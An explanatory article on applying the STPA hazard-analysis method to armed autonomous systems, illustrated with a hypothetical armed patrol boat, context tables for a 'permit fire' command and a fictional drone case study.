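# STPA hazard analysis of armed autonomous systems

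## How STPA works and what counts as an armed autonomous system

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working out, before an accident happens, which commands in a system could be dangerous, under what conditions, and why a person or machine might give them. Engineers have applied it to aircraft, railways, power plants, medical pumps and weapons, including the American ballistic missile defence system in 2006. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at MIT, devised STPA to put into practice her theory of accidents, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). According to STAMP, accidents come from inadequate control of a system's behaviour, whether or not any part has failed. Leveson gave an early account of the method in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (2004), and Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out its present form in a handbook for engineers.

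An armed autonomous system is a platform that carries a weapon and performs some of its functions, possibly including the choice of target, without a person directing each step. STPA starts from a map of who commands what. Autonomy moves some commands from people to software, so an analyst has to identify those commands early in the analysis.

### Why Leveson proposed a new theory of accidents

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) traces her work on safety to a phone call from a Hughes Aircraft engineer who was struggling with what he called "software safety" on a torpedo project. By about 2000 she had become discouraged because engineers' diligent safety analyses did not seem to have much effect on accidents, and she decided that the assumptions behind the standard techniques were at fault.

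Two of those techniques come up throughout the literature on STPA. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers ask how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start with an unwanted event, such as an explosion, and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Leveson and Thomas illustrate this kind of reasoning with a pressure tank. Moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts, and fragments hit people or equipment. An engineer can interrupt this sequence at any step, for example by using stronger metal or putting a barrier around the tank.

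Analyzing a system part by part works if each part operates independently, behaves the same alone as it does in the whole system, and has no part in feedback loops. Engineers who want to calculate a probability must also assume that failures occur at random. A corroding tank meets these conditions closely enough, but software and people do not. A program repeats the same unwanted action whenever it receives the inputs that trigger it, and an operator reacts to whatever the display shows.

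In the STPA Handbook, Leveson and Thomas describe a case in which Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles and one pilot carried out a planned test by aiming at the aircraft in front and firing a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the launch software was designed to substitute another missile whenever the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software launched a live missile from a better position. The pilot had followed instructions and the software had met its specification. The handbook deliberately omits references and gives no date or accident report, so the case is better read as an illustration than as evidence.

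The loss of Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, is a similar case. When the landing legs unfolded, their sensors produced false signals, as engineers knew they would, but nobody had written this into the software requirements. The software registered a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. Leveson classes this as a "system accident", Charles Perrow's term for accidents that arise from interactions among parts.

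How far the older methods miss such cases depends partly on what "failure" means. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive governing these weapons, uses the word broadly to include human error, coding errors, jamming and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The live missile launch was certainly a failure by that definition. Leveson uses the word only for a part that does not do what its specification requires, and she argues that analysts who search for broken parts will tend to overlook a bad specification.

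STAMP attributes accidents to inadequate control and treats component failure as one cause among several. A safety constraint is a condition the system must meet to avoid a dangerous state. One of the handbook's examples is preventing the accidental detonation of weapons. Designers, operators, managers and regulators all help enforce these constraints, and an accident means that enforcement was inadequate somewhere.

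### The control loop

The basic unit of a STAMP model is a control loop, such as the automatic brakes of an airliner. The brake computer is the controller, its command to brake is a control action, and the wheels and their brakes are the controlled process. The computer receives feedback, such as wheel speed and a signal from switches that close when the landing gear bears weight. It uses this feedback to build a process model, a representation of whether the aircraft is landed or airborne and skidding or rolling. The control algorithm is the set of rules the computer uses to choose commands based on the process model.

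For a human controller, the process model is what the person believes, and the control algorithm is a procedure or a habit. These shared terms let an analyst put a pilot, a computer and a headquarters in one diagram.

Many accidents in the literature were caused by a process model that did not match the world. Leveson and Thomas describe an airliner that landed on a very wet runway. Its software sensibly prevented the pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, and it inferred a landing from wheel rotation and the weight on the wheels. Because the wheels skimmed over the water, the software's process model still represented the aircraft as in flight. The pilots could not engage reverse thrust, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

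### The four steps

An STPA begins with a list of losses, the outcomes that the people responsible have decided are unacceptable. *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020), a set of MIT teaching slides, gives four for military systems: death or injury among non-hostile forces, loss of the mission, loss of sensitive information, and loss of or unintended damage to equipment. Read literally, "non-hostile forces" leaves out civilians, so an analyst of an armed drone would want to add them. The wording matters because every later finding has to trace back to a loss on the list.

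The analyst derives hazards from the losses. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions, and it has to be something the designers can influence and want to prevent. Leveson and Thomas point out that "aircraft in flight" cannot be a hazard, because aircraft are meant to fly. For the same reason, "weapon fires" cannot be a hazard for a weapon. The analyst has to specify a narrower state, such as the weapon engaging a person or object outside the set its commander intended. Inverting that hazard gives the safety constraint that the weapon must not engage anything outside that set.

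The analyst next draws the control structure, a diagram of the control loops arranged by authority, with commands running down the page and feedback running up. It records which commands exist, but doesn't assume that anyone obeys them. It also leaves out most of the hardware at first. An order from a remote pilot to a drone may pass through a console, a network switch, a transmitter, a satellite and a receiver, but the first diagram needs only the pilot, the drone and the order. Even a diagram this simple can expose a flaw, such as a controller that has the authority to give a command but gets no feedback about when the command is safe.

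The analyst then takes each control action in turn and looks for circumstances that would make it an unsafe control action (UCA), one that leads to a hazard in a particular context. There are four ways this can happen, shown here with the automatic brakes:

- The controller does not give the command when the system needs it. The computer fails to brake after landing.
- The controller gives the command when it is dangerous. The computer brakes during a normal takeoff, or brakes one side harder than the other.
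- The controller gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order. The computer waits too long after touchdown.
- The controller stops a continuous command too soon or holds it too long. The computer releases the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

Leveson and Thomas call these four categories provably complete. Each UCA must state the context that makes the command unsafe, since designers would not include a command that was unsafe in every context. Analysts often list the possible contexts in context tables. A weapon can be dangerous both when it fires and when it doesn't. For example, a ship's gun can cause deaths by not firing at an incoming missile, just as it can by firing at a friendly aircraft.

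Analysts record an unsafe control action (UCA) even when an existing safeguard could compensate for it. For example, if an aircraft's computer might fail to brake, they record that omission even though the pilots can brake by hand, because the manual brakes might also be inadequate. At this step of STPA, analysts assume the worst case regardless of how likely it is.

Finally, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which describe how hazards could arise. Some explain why a controller might give an unsafe command or withhold a necessary one, for example, because a sensor sends wrong data, a software rule omits a case, or an operator misreads a screen. Others explain why a correct command might not be carried out, for example, because a radio link drops it or an actuator jams. Engineers turn the scenarios into design changes, requirements, operator procedures and tests. Older studies may use Leveson's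 2011 numbering, in which step 1 is the search for unsafe control actions and step 2 is the search for their causes.

STPA has a related method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), which is also based on STAMP. Investigators use CAST after a loss to find out which controls were inadequate and why. They can work from evidence of an accident that has happened, while an STPA analyst has to imagine the accident in advance.

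### Three arrangements of human involvement

There is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. The US Department of Defense's January 2023 directive applies the term to any weapon that, once someone has activated it, can choose its own targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator". A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. A UN group of governmental experts settled on similar provisional wording in the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, and added that a weapon can still fit the description when a person has set the parameters of its targets.

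The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the American definitions depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and much less on how sophisticated the technology is. This makes them fairly easy to translate into STPA terms, because an STPA analyst identifies who can issue each command.

| Arrangement | Who gives the command to attack | What the person can still do | Usual label |
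|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each attack | The person | Approve or refuse | Human in the loop; semi-autonomous |
| A person supervises | The machine | Watch and stop the attack | Human on the loop; operator-supervised |
| No person can intervene | The machine | Nothing after activation | Human out of the loop; fully autonomous |

The table simplifies these categories. The Department of Defense counts operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon because they too can attack without further input. It counts many "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target, even though that person may be unable to call the missile back. Approving an attack and stopping one are separate control actions, so an analyst needs to record both. Control can also change during a mission. If an enemy jams the link to a supervised weapon and the weapon carries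 on, nobody can intervene any longer, whatever its official category.

None of these arrangements is new. In the 1980s the United States fielded the Patriot missile system and the Navy's Close-In Weapon System, both of which can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human, as Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn write in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that finds and attacks radar emitters, has arguably met the American definition of an autonomous weapon since the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026).

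Horowitz and Kahn, both former Pentagon officials, exclude software that recommends targets to commanders because they do not consider it a weapon system. CSIS favours treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. An STPA analyst does not have to settle this dispute, because the analyst chooses the system's boundary. Targeting software belongs in the control structure if its output shapes the process model of whoever gives the order to fire.

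### Autonomy by function

Autonomy belongs to particular functions, so asking whether a whole platform is autonomous tends to mislead. A person may direct some of a weapon's functions, which can include navigating, searching for targets, recognising and tracking them, timing the shot and steering to impact, and leave the rest to software. The Department of Defense allows a semi-autonomous weapon to do nearly all of this itself, including timing its fire, as long as an operator decides which targets to engage.

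Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, mixed human and autonomous control. According to Just Security, human operators made the final selection of targets on their screens. The drones could adjust their own flight paths after losing the radio signal, identify and prioritise targets with onboard computer vision, and detonate on impact without a command. There might therefore have been no one able to intervene in navigation or detonation. An analyst would draw a separate control loop for each function, with a different controller at the top of some of them.

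A change in policy can move a function from one arrangement to another without any change to the hardware. Anduril, an American defence company, makes the Altius attack drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another. Just Security reports that the company has marketed the Altius as having an "operator on the loop", which implies supervision, but that its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each target. Under that practice the operator gives the command to attack, and an STPA would examine what the operator sees before giving it. If a military ran the same drone under supervision, the software would give the command, and the operator could only abort the attack, which might happen too late.

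## Drawing the control structure and finding unsafe control actions

A hypothetical uncrewed patrol boat carries a gun and guards merchant ships in a busy strait. The boat steers itself, and its software identifies vessels that may be about to attack the ships. An operator on shore must approve each target before the gun can fire. This example is complicated enough to illustrate all four steps of STPA, and the analysis begins with a difficulty that most systems do not have.

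### Whose harm counts as a loss

The designers of an airliner can list any death or injury as a loss, but the designers of a gun have to leave some out, because otherwise the gun's intended use would count as an accident. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to identify everyone with a stake in the system, ask what each of them values, turn each value into a loss, and write down any loss they have deliberately excluded. For a weapon, the exclusion covers the death or injury of enemy fighters who are still fighting, and everyone else's death or injury has to go on the list.

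A radiotherapy machine raises a milder version of the problem, since radiation that kills a tumour also damages healthy tissue. Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, takes a proton therapy machine as an example and defines the hazard as irradiating a prohibited part of the patient. The relevant facts are then the area the beam is about to hit and the areas it must not hit, which a radiation oncologist defines. The same approach works for the boat, except that the rules of engagement (a military's orders on when its forces may use force) define what it must not hit. But unlike a tumour, which remains a target for the whole session, a crew can stop being a lawful target within a minute by surrendering.

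The choice of stakeholders affects the list of losses. *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements* (Carter, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2017) starts its military variant of STPA with a structured discussion among commanders, operators, designers and maintenance technicians. Its example of an unacceptable loss for an armed drone is a friendly casualty. It mentions collateral damage as another possible loss, but nobody in the discussion represents the civilians who would suffer it. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (TAID Working Group, 2025) does count civilians around the target among an armed drone's stakeholders.

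For the patrol boat, a reasonable list has four losses:

- L-1: death or injury of civilians, or of anyone who is surrendering or too badly hurt to fight
- L-2: death or injury among the boat's own or allied forces
- L-3: death or injury aboard the ships the boat is guarding, or the loss of those ships
- L-4: an armed clash that the government has not authorised

Under L-3, failing to defend is a loss. Without it, the safest patrol boat would be one with its gun permanently locked. Analysts may also need to rank the losses. Carter and colleagues suggest that commanders might consider friendly casualties worse than failing to destroy a target. That ranking is fairly easy when missing a target only means the mission fails, but it is harder for the boat because people may die whether or not it fires.

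Three hazards follow from the losses:

- H-1: the boat fires where it can hit people or objects it may not attack (L-1, L-2)
- H-2: the boat uses force outside the limits its government has set (L-4)
- H-3: the boat leaves a guarded ship exposed to an attack it could stop (L-3)

Leveson and Thomas warn against using words such as "accidental" and "unintended" to describe a hazard. For example, defining the hazard as "the boat fires accidentally" would leave out a deliberate shot at a ferry that the operator had mistaken for a warship.

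### Six levels of command

The control structure for the boat has six levels, with the highest authority at the top.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Government and military headquarters | Issue rules of engagement; set the waters where the boat may use force | Mission and incident reports |
| Commander | Start or end a patrol; delegate or withdraw the authority to approve targets; abort | The operator's reports; a chart of known vessels |
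| Remote operator | Approve a target; abort; arm the gun or make it safe | Video; the target's track; the boat's position; the state of the gun |
| Onboard mission software | Steer; permit fire; withdraw permission | Radar, cameras and navigation; status of fire control |
| Fire control | Aim; fire | Direction of the gun; whether it is armed |
| Safe-and-arm mechanism | Allow or block firing | Position of its own lock |

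The commands in the first two rows are slow and work through people, but they are still control actions. *Meaningful human command* (2023), a study of orders that commanders could give to autonomous weapons in advance, summarises the Australian military's version of these upper levels, in which the decision to use a weapon includes targeting permissions, operating parameters, rules of engagement, targeting directives and authorisations. An analyst can ask the same questions about any of these as about a brake command. For instance, headquarters might issue new rules of engagement too late after a ceasefire.

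To fill in the feedback column, Leveson and Thomas ask what information each controller needs to meet its responsibilities and where that information would come from. The mission software must hold fire when a bystander is in the way, so it needs radar, cameras and the boat's heading to determine who is in the area the shots could reach. The operator must call off an attack when the target's crew surrenders, so the operator needs to see the crew, and the only source in the table is the video. If the link is too poor to show a person on a deck, no controller in the diagram can recognise a surrender.

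The "arm" command goes directly from the operator to the safe-and-arm mechanism, skipping the two levels between them, as control structures allow. A mistaken "permit fire" from the software therefore cannot fire the gun on its own, as long as the two protections do not share a fault. Both the operator and the commander can issue "abort". Leveson and Thomas describe the trade-off in such an arrangement: either person can stop the attack without going through a chain of command, but each may assume that the other will do it.

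### How much detail to draw

The number of levels, six here, is the analyst's choice. Carter and colleagues suggest that a typical mission might have three: the mission planner, the operator and the physical system. A three-level diagram of the patrol boat would combine the mission software, fire control and the safe-and-arm mechanism into one box labelled "boat". "Permit fire" would then happen inside that box, and the analyst would not be prompted to ask when it was dangerous. A diagram can also be too detailed. Splitting fire control into the motors that turn the gun would add dozens of commands without adding any decision about who might be harmed.

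Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with broad functions and adding detail where the analysis needs it. For an armed system, a sensible point to stop is when each decision to use or withhold force has its own arrow.

An analyst can also divide the system by kind of decision. Yang, Di and colleagues do this for a self-driving car on motorways in *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*. Their strategic controller decides where the car is going, including whether to set out and whether to break off the trip and bring the car to a low-risk state. The tactical controller plans manoeuvres. The operational controller steers and brakes to follow the planned path, and it is not responsible for judging whether the path is safe, because the tactical controller has already checked this. Yang and colleagues argue that narrowing each controller's task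 limits the number of loss scenarios an analyst has to consider. They report 13 system-level hazards and 24 control flows from a project with a car manufacturer, but no comparison with a structure divided another way.

On the patrol boat, the strategic decisions would be whether to patrol and when to return. The tactical decisions would be which vessel to approach, whether to warn it and whether to permit fire. The operational decisions would be how to steer and how to keep the gun pointed at the target. This division suits software that does many things at once, and it makes clear that good aiming cannot compensate for a bad choice of target. But it doesn't record who has the authority to make each decision, which is the main reason to draw the diagram for a weapon. The analyst can keep the six levels and divide only the mission software into strategic, tactical and operational parts.

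Yang and colleagues also treat the surrounding traffic as part of what the car controls, because a horn or an indicator light changes what other drivers do. Similarly, a warning signal at sea may clear fishing boats out of the way, and a fast approach may make a nervous crew think it is under attack.

### Writing down an unsafe control action

Until Thomas's dissertation, analysts looked for unsafe control actions with little to guide them beyond the four general types. Thomas proposed a fixed form with four elements, written (SC, T, CA, Co):

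- SC, the source controller, is whoever or whatever can give the command.
- T, the type, is either "provided" or "not provided".
- CA is the control action.
- Co, the context, is the set of conditions that makes giving or withholding the command hazardous.

For the patrol boat, one such entry is (mission software, provided, permit fire, danger zone is not clear), which can cause H-1. In the STPA Handbook, Leveson and Thomas count this link to the hazard as a fifth part of the statement.

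Thomas then breaks the context down into variables and values. For example, "danger zone" is a variable with the values "clear" and "not clear". This makes vague entries more precise. In one of Thomas's examples, a space station's robotic arm captures a visiting spacecraft "too early", which is too vague to write a requirement from. Restating this as capturing the spacecraft while its thrusters are on shows what the arm's controller has to check. The variables can also be used to test any design, because the controller's process model must contain at least every variable that appears in its hazardous contexts.

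The variables come from the hazards. H-1 depends on whom the boat is about to hit and whether it may attack them. H-2 depends on where the boat is and who has approved the attack. That gives four conditions for "permit fire":

- The target is hostile, meaning that the rules of engagement allow the boat to attack it at this moment. A crew that surrenders stops being hostile in this sense.
- The boat is in the permitted area.
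- The danger zone is clear, meaning that nobody the boat may not attack is anywhere the shots could reach.
- The authorisation is valid, meaning that someone entitled to approve this attack has done so and the approval has not lapsed.

The analyst can break each of these conditions down further. Whether the danger zone is clear depends on the gun's direction, the boat's motion, and the position and course of every vessel nearby. Thomas organises such details in a hierarchy under the top-level variables, so the analyst can start with four conditions and refine them later.

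### Sixteen contexts for "permit fire"

Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways. A context table lists the combinations and records whether the command would be hazardous in each. Many rows can be merged, because once one condition fails, the others make no difference.

| Target hostile | In permitted area | Danger zone clear | Authorisation valid | Contexts | Giving "permit fire" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
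| No | Either | Either | Either | 8 | Hazardous |
| Yes | No | Either | Either | 4 | Hazardous |
| Yes | Yes | No | Either | 2 | Hazardous |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 1 | Hazardous |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | Acceptable |

Giving the command is hazardous in 15 contexts and acceptable in one. An experienced naval officer could probably have written the same rule (fire only if all four conditions hold) without a table. The table is still useful at this stage, for example to show how much the result depends on the list of losses. If the stakeholders had left out L-4, the unauthorised clash, firing at a hostile vessel with the danger zone clear would not count as hazardous, even from outside the permitted area or without a valid authorisation. That would reduce the number of hazardous contexts from 15 to 12.

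What counts as a "yes" in the authorisation column depends on the level of autonomy. If a person approves each attack, the entry is "yes" when the operator has approved this target and the approval is still in force. If a person only supervises, it is "yes" whenever the commander's standing authority applies and nobody has cancelled it. If nobody can intervene, it is "yes" from launch until a preset limit of time or place. The 16 contexts are the same in all three arrangements, but in the last one the authorisation can remain formally valid long after the person who gave it would have withdrawn it.

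Context tables grow quickly. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 contexts. Thomas calls the procedure a "brute-force" approach and shows how software can generate the combinations from lists of controllers, commands, variables and values. Engineers then need only strike out the combinations that are not hazardous.

### When withholding the command is also hazardous

To analyze cases where "permit fire" is not given, the analyst needs a fifth condition, whether an attack on a guarded ship is under way, which doubles the number of contexts to 32. Suppose for simplicity that a hostile target during an attack is always the attacker. Withholding the command is then hazardous in the eight contexts where an attack is under way and the target is hostile, because the guarded ship remains exposed (H-3).

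In one of the eight, the other conditions hold too, and the boat should fire. In the remaining seven, firing is hazardous and so is not firing. Thomas gives a formal test for such conflicts. Let HP be true when providing a command in some context causes a hazard, let HNP be true when not providing it causes a hazard, and let R be true when the controller is required to provide it. A safe set of requirements has to satisfy two rules in every context:

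- If HP is true, R must be false.
- If HNP is true, R must be true.

When HP and HNP are both true, no value of R satisfies both rules. Software can detect the contradiction but usually cannot resolve it. If the engineers have ranked the hazards, the software can pick the lesser one, though Thomas considers it better, and often possible, to redesign the system to avoid both. For a train on fire between stations, Thomas suggests letting passengers escape into the next carriage while the brakes stop the train, so that they can get away from the smoke without leaving a moving train.

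The boat's seven conflicts fall into two groups. In three, the danger zone is clear of bystanders, and the only objection to firing is that the boat is outside its area or lacks authorisation. Policy can settle these in advance, for example with a rule on defending guarded ships under attack. In the other four, someone the boat may not attack is within reach of the shots. A better rule will not save both that person and the guarded ship, so the designers have to look for another solution, such as moving the boat to a different line of fire or warning the bystander away early. If they find none, they have to decide whose death is the lesser hazard, and the analysis at least makes the people accountable for that decision aware of it.

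Without the "not provided" rows, the analysis would favor a boat that never does anything. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (Petzold and von Hanxleden, 2024) addresses a similar problem in control software generated automatically from STPA results. Constraints that forbid hazardous commands do not guarantee that a controller will do anything useful, so the paper adds a list of "desired control actions" alongside the unsafe ones.

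### Timing and duration

"Too late" is hard to write as a requirement. Petzold and von Hanxleden translate context tables into temporal logic, a notation for stating what must hold from one step of a program to the next. They found that earlier translation rules by Abdulkhaleq and colleagues rejected some sequences in which the command came on time.

Even "not provided" can mean either that the controller must give the command at every step while the context lasts or that it must give the command at least once before the context ends. Suppose an attack on a guarded ship lasts 40 seconds. Under the second meaning, permission to fire in the 40th second satisfies the requirement, although the ship may already be sinking. Petzold and von Hanxleden choose the second meaning and handle delay with a separate "too late" rule, which requires the command at the first step where the context holds. Leveson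 and Thomas instead use a time limit and let engineers fill in the number of seconds.

The choice of context can conceal a delay. "Authorisation is valid" is one of the conditions for "permit fire", so the software can be late only after the operator has approved the target. If the operator takes 35 of the 40 seconds to decide, the software is still not late. The analyst has to examine "approve target" as a separate control action of the operator to find that delay.

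The table often already covers a command given "too early" under another context. For example, permitting fire before the operator has approved the target is the same as permitting it without a valid authorisation. Thomas still keeps separate columns for early and late commands, because analysts who considered them explicitly tended to find more hazards.

Duration matters if "permit fire" is a continuous signal. The rule that Petzold and von Hanxleden give for a command held too long is:

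G((cv ∧ ca) → X(¬cv → ¬ca))

Here cv stands for the context in which the command belongs, ca for the command itself, G for "at every step" and X for "at the next step". If the software is giving the command while the context holds, it must stop as soon as the context ends. On the armed boat, the software has to withdraw permission to fire as soon as a fishing boat enters the danger zone. The software can follow this rule exactly, but shots already in the air will still land, so the danger zone has to include any water that a bystander could reach while the shots are in flight.

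Permission can also stop too soon. If the radar briefly loses the target behind a wave and the software withdraws permission, the guarded ship is exposed while the attack continues. The designers have to specify whether the old authorisation still applies when the radar picks up a target again, since the new track might be a different vessel.

If the designers split the signal into two commands, "permit fire" and "withdraw permission", problems of duration become problems of timing. For example, holding permission too long becomes withdrawing it too late. Leveson and Thomas point out that the analysis covers the same cases either way.

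### The command to abort

On the patrol boat, an "abort" command can be unsafe in every way that STPA considers, although engineers tend to think of it as the safe option, and on a test range it may be. The operator may fail to send it when a target's crew surrenders after approval. The operator may mistake one vessel for another and send it while the target is attacking a guarded ship. It may come too late, after the gun has fired. It may also arrive out of order. If the link delays an approval until after the abort arrives, a simple program will treat the approval as the latest instruction. If the operator has to hold down the abort signal, letting go too soon may allow the attack to resume.

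Some weapons cannot be aborted during part of their flight. The TAID Working Group's case study describes one, a small attack drone that an operator flies by video and that can finish its approach on its own. The case is fictional and was written to discuss human factors. It is not an STPA, but it contains most of the material needed for one.

The operator is supporting a battalion trying to stop enemy armoured personnel carriers. It is her third mission with the new autonomous mode. She must be certain the mode is off as the drone crosses her own lines, because the drone has little processing power and cannot tell friend from foe when both sides use similar vehicles. Once the enemy vehicles are in view, she has to choose between flying the drone in by hand, which fails if jamming cuts the link, and relying on the software, which may struggle with fast vehicles in clouds of dust. A teammate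 reports that another operator has just lost a drone on a manual approach. She switches to the autonomous mode and confirms the mode and the target on her screen. Her teammate confirms that the enemy is still some distance from friendly troops. The video cuts out several hundred metres from the target, so her teammate, who is watching through a second aircraft, has to tell her that the drone hit it.

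In STPA terms, the operator gives two commands, "enable autonomous engagement" and "confirm target". When the link fails, she can no longer send commands or receive feedback. The working group notes that she would not know whether the drone was still heading for the target, why the connection had dropped, or whether the software was malfunctioning. It concludes that commanders have to settle the rules of engagement and the order of recovery actions beforehand, which it calls a "human-before-the-loop" approach. The recovery options it mentions include continuing to the target, hovering until the link returns, and self-destructing.

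That solution moves control actions higher in the hierarchy and earlier in time. "Abort if the link is lost near friendly troops" becomes an instruction that someone loads before take-off, and its context is limited to what the drone can detect. This drone cannot detect whether a vehicle is friendly, so an instruction that depends on that condition would be useless, however carefully the commander had worded it. The confirmation screen protects against an operator enabling the mode by mistake, but not against the drone losing the confirmed vehicle in the dust. The working group asks whether the drone would then try to reacquire the same target or look for another, and leaves the question open.

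### From unsafe commands to constraints and loss scenarios

Analysts invert unsafe control actions to get safety constraints, as they do with hazards. Here are two from the patrol boat:

| Unsafe control action | Safety constraint |
|---|---|
| The mission software gives "permit fire" when the danger zone is not clear (H-1) | The mission software must not give "permit fire" unless the danger zone is clear |
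| The operator does not give "abort" when the target's crew surrenders after approval (H-1) | The operator must give "abort" within X seconds of the surrender |

Both constraints refer to the true state of the world. Leveson and Thomas insist on this. They treat "the software permits fire because it wrongly registers the zone as clear" as a mistake at this step because it confuses the unsafe command with one of its causes. But no controller has direct access to the true state, so for each constraint the analyst has to ask how the controller could be wrong about that state.

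The software will permit fire when its process model shows all four conditions in the context table as met. In the table's other 15 contexts, at least one condition is unmet, and each is a starting point for a loss scenario in which the process model wrongly shows all four as met. The opposite errors, in which the boat should fire but the process model shows some condition as unmet, leave the guarded ship unprotected.

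Leveson and Thomas list four general reasons for a wrong process model, and any of them could cause the software to miss a fishing boat in the line of fire. The radar might merge the fishing boat and the target into one contact, giving the software wrong information. The radar might show two contacts correctly, but the software might discard the smaller one as sea clutter. Such errors are harder to predict when the software has learned to recognise targets from examples. The information might be correct but several seconds old. Or the armed boat might have no sensor that can see past the target, so a lack of detections there doesn't show that the area is clear. The designers have to decide what the software does in that last case. If it treats an unknown area as clear, it will sooner or later permit fire at something the sensors cannot detect.

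The process model might also be right while the control algorithm is wrong. Suppose the software checks the danger zone only once, when the operator approves the target. The fishing boat arrives ten seconds later, and the radar tracks it correctly, but the software still permits fire.

A loss scenario should describe the full sequence of events, because a list of separate causes ("radar fault", "old data") hides how they combine. One possible scenario for the second constraint begins when the operator approves a hostile vessel as a target. The vessel's crew then stops the engines and comes on deck with raised hands. Jamming has blurred the video, and the operator can see that the vessel has stopped but assumes that the software would flag a surrender. The software has no variable for surrender, because its designers assumed that the operator would be watching. The autonomous boat fires on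 the surrendering crew, although no part has failed apart from the degraded video. Fixing this would take a change to the design rather than operator training. The designers could require a new approval whenever the target's behaviour changes, or require the software to withdraw permission when the video falls below a stated quality.

Other scenarios begin with a correct command. For example, the mission software withdraws permission, but fire control has stored the earlier permission. Fire control might even act as if it had permission when nobody gave it. To cover security, Leveson and Thomas also ask, for both kinds of scenario, how an adversary could cause the same result on purpose. In an armed drone example from Carter and colleagues, the operator fires at an area that contains friendly troops because the sensors indicated that none were there. The cause could be as simple as a denial-of-service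 attack, which floods a sensor or network until it stops working properly.

Some constraints apply after a hazard has arisen. If a bystander enters the danger zone once the boat has permission to fire, the boat must detect this and withdraw the permission. Making this a separate requirement forces the designers to provide a sensor to detect the bystander, a command to withdraw permission, and enough time to do both.

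### Conditions nobody listed

Leveson and Thomas claim that the four types of unsafe control action are complete only as a list of the ways a command can be unsafe, and even that list has grown. Thomas recalls that early uses of STPA did not include commands applied for too long, which were added in 2011 after the context procedure revealed hazards that analysts had missed.

No comparable claim holds for the contexts. Thomas acknowledges that the approach "still relies on the user's ability" to identify the relevant variables and values, and argues that every other method has the same problem in a less visible form. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), a case study of STPA with ChatGPT, likewise describes the search for unsafe control actions as highly dependent on the analyst's expertise. A program can generate every combination of the listed variables for engineers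 to strike out, but it does not identify variables missing from the list.

Analysts can reduce the risk by deriving variables from the hazards, as Thomas does, and by questioning people with different experience. Carter and colleagues tried their structured discussion with two commanders, two designers and an analyst, using a small reconnaissance drone as the test case. They asked the participants what they would do if the system lost some function mid-mission, which is a good way to find conditions that nobody would think to put in a table. For the patrol boat, a fisherman from the strait might contribute more than a third commander.

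Suppose pirates have seized a fishing boat and are using it to attack a merchant ship, with the fishermen locked below deck. The rules of engagement allow the patrol boat to attack the vessel, the patrol boat is in its permitted area, no other vessel is within reach of the shots, and the operator has approved the target. If the analysts defined the danger zone as the water around the target, all four conditions hold, and the case falls in the only row of the context table where firing is acceptable, even though the fishermen are aboard.

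## Layered controls and how to model them

A designer worried about the fishermen locked below deck could add another protection to the patrol boat, such as requiring a second person to approve every attack. Most weapons already have several protections, including locks, software checks, limits on where the weapon may operate, and an abort command. Engineers layer controls so that one will hold if another fails. How much a new layer helps depends largely on what it has in common with the existing ones.

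### A row of barriers

In the best-known model of layered protection, the psychologist James Reason compared a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes a version in which a series of barriers stands between a hazard and the people it could harm. Each barrier has holes that open and close at random, and harm follows when all the holes line up. On the patrol boat, the slices might be the software's check of the danger zone, the operator's approval, the lock on the gun and the abort command.

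Leveson and Thomas treat Reason's Swiss cheese model as a chain-of-events model, essentially equivalent to a row of falling dominoes. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* classes it the same way. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins considers the domino comparison a serious error. In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023), an essay for a volume in Reason's honour, he argues that a falling domino is enough to knock over the next one, whereas Reason never assumed that one failed barrier brings down the next. In Reason's model, an accident happens only if every barrier fails. Hopkins adds that Reason traced the holes in the barriers back to organisational decisions, sometimes made years earlier, and that STAMP is very similar to Reason's approach.

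Hopkins seems to be right about the dominoes. But the barrier model has another weakness when used to foresee accidents: it shows that protections can fail, but not what each one needs in order to work. When the Navy pilot's aircraft launched a live missile instead of a dummy, the software did what its designers had specified. An investigator could call the bad specification a hole afterward, but a diagram of barriers would have given nobody much reason to look for it beforehand.

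### Protections as control loops

STAMP also includes barriers, which Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, counts as one form of control, along with backup components, maintenance procedures, regulation and organisational culture. But an analyst who draws a protection as a control loop has to show how some controller has the authority to act, feedback that shows when to act, and enough time for the action to take effect.

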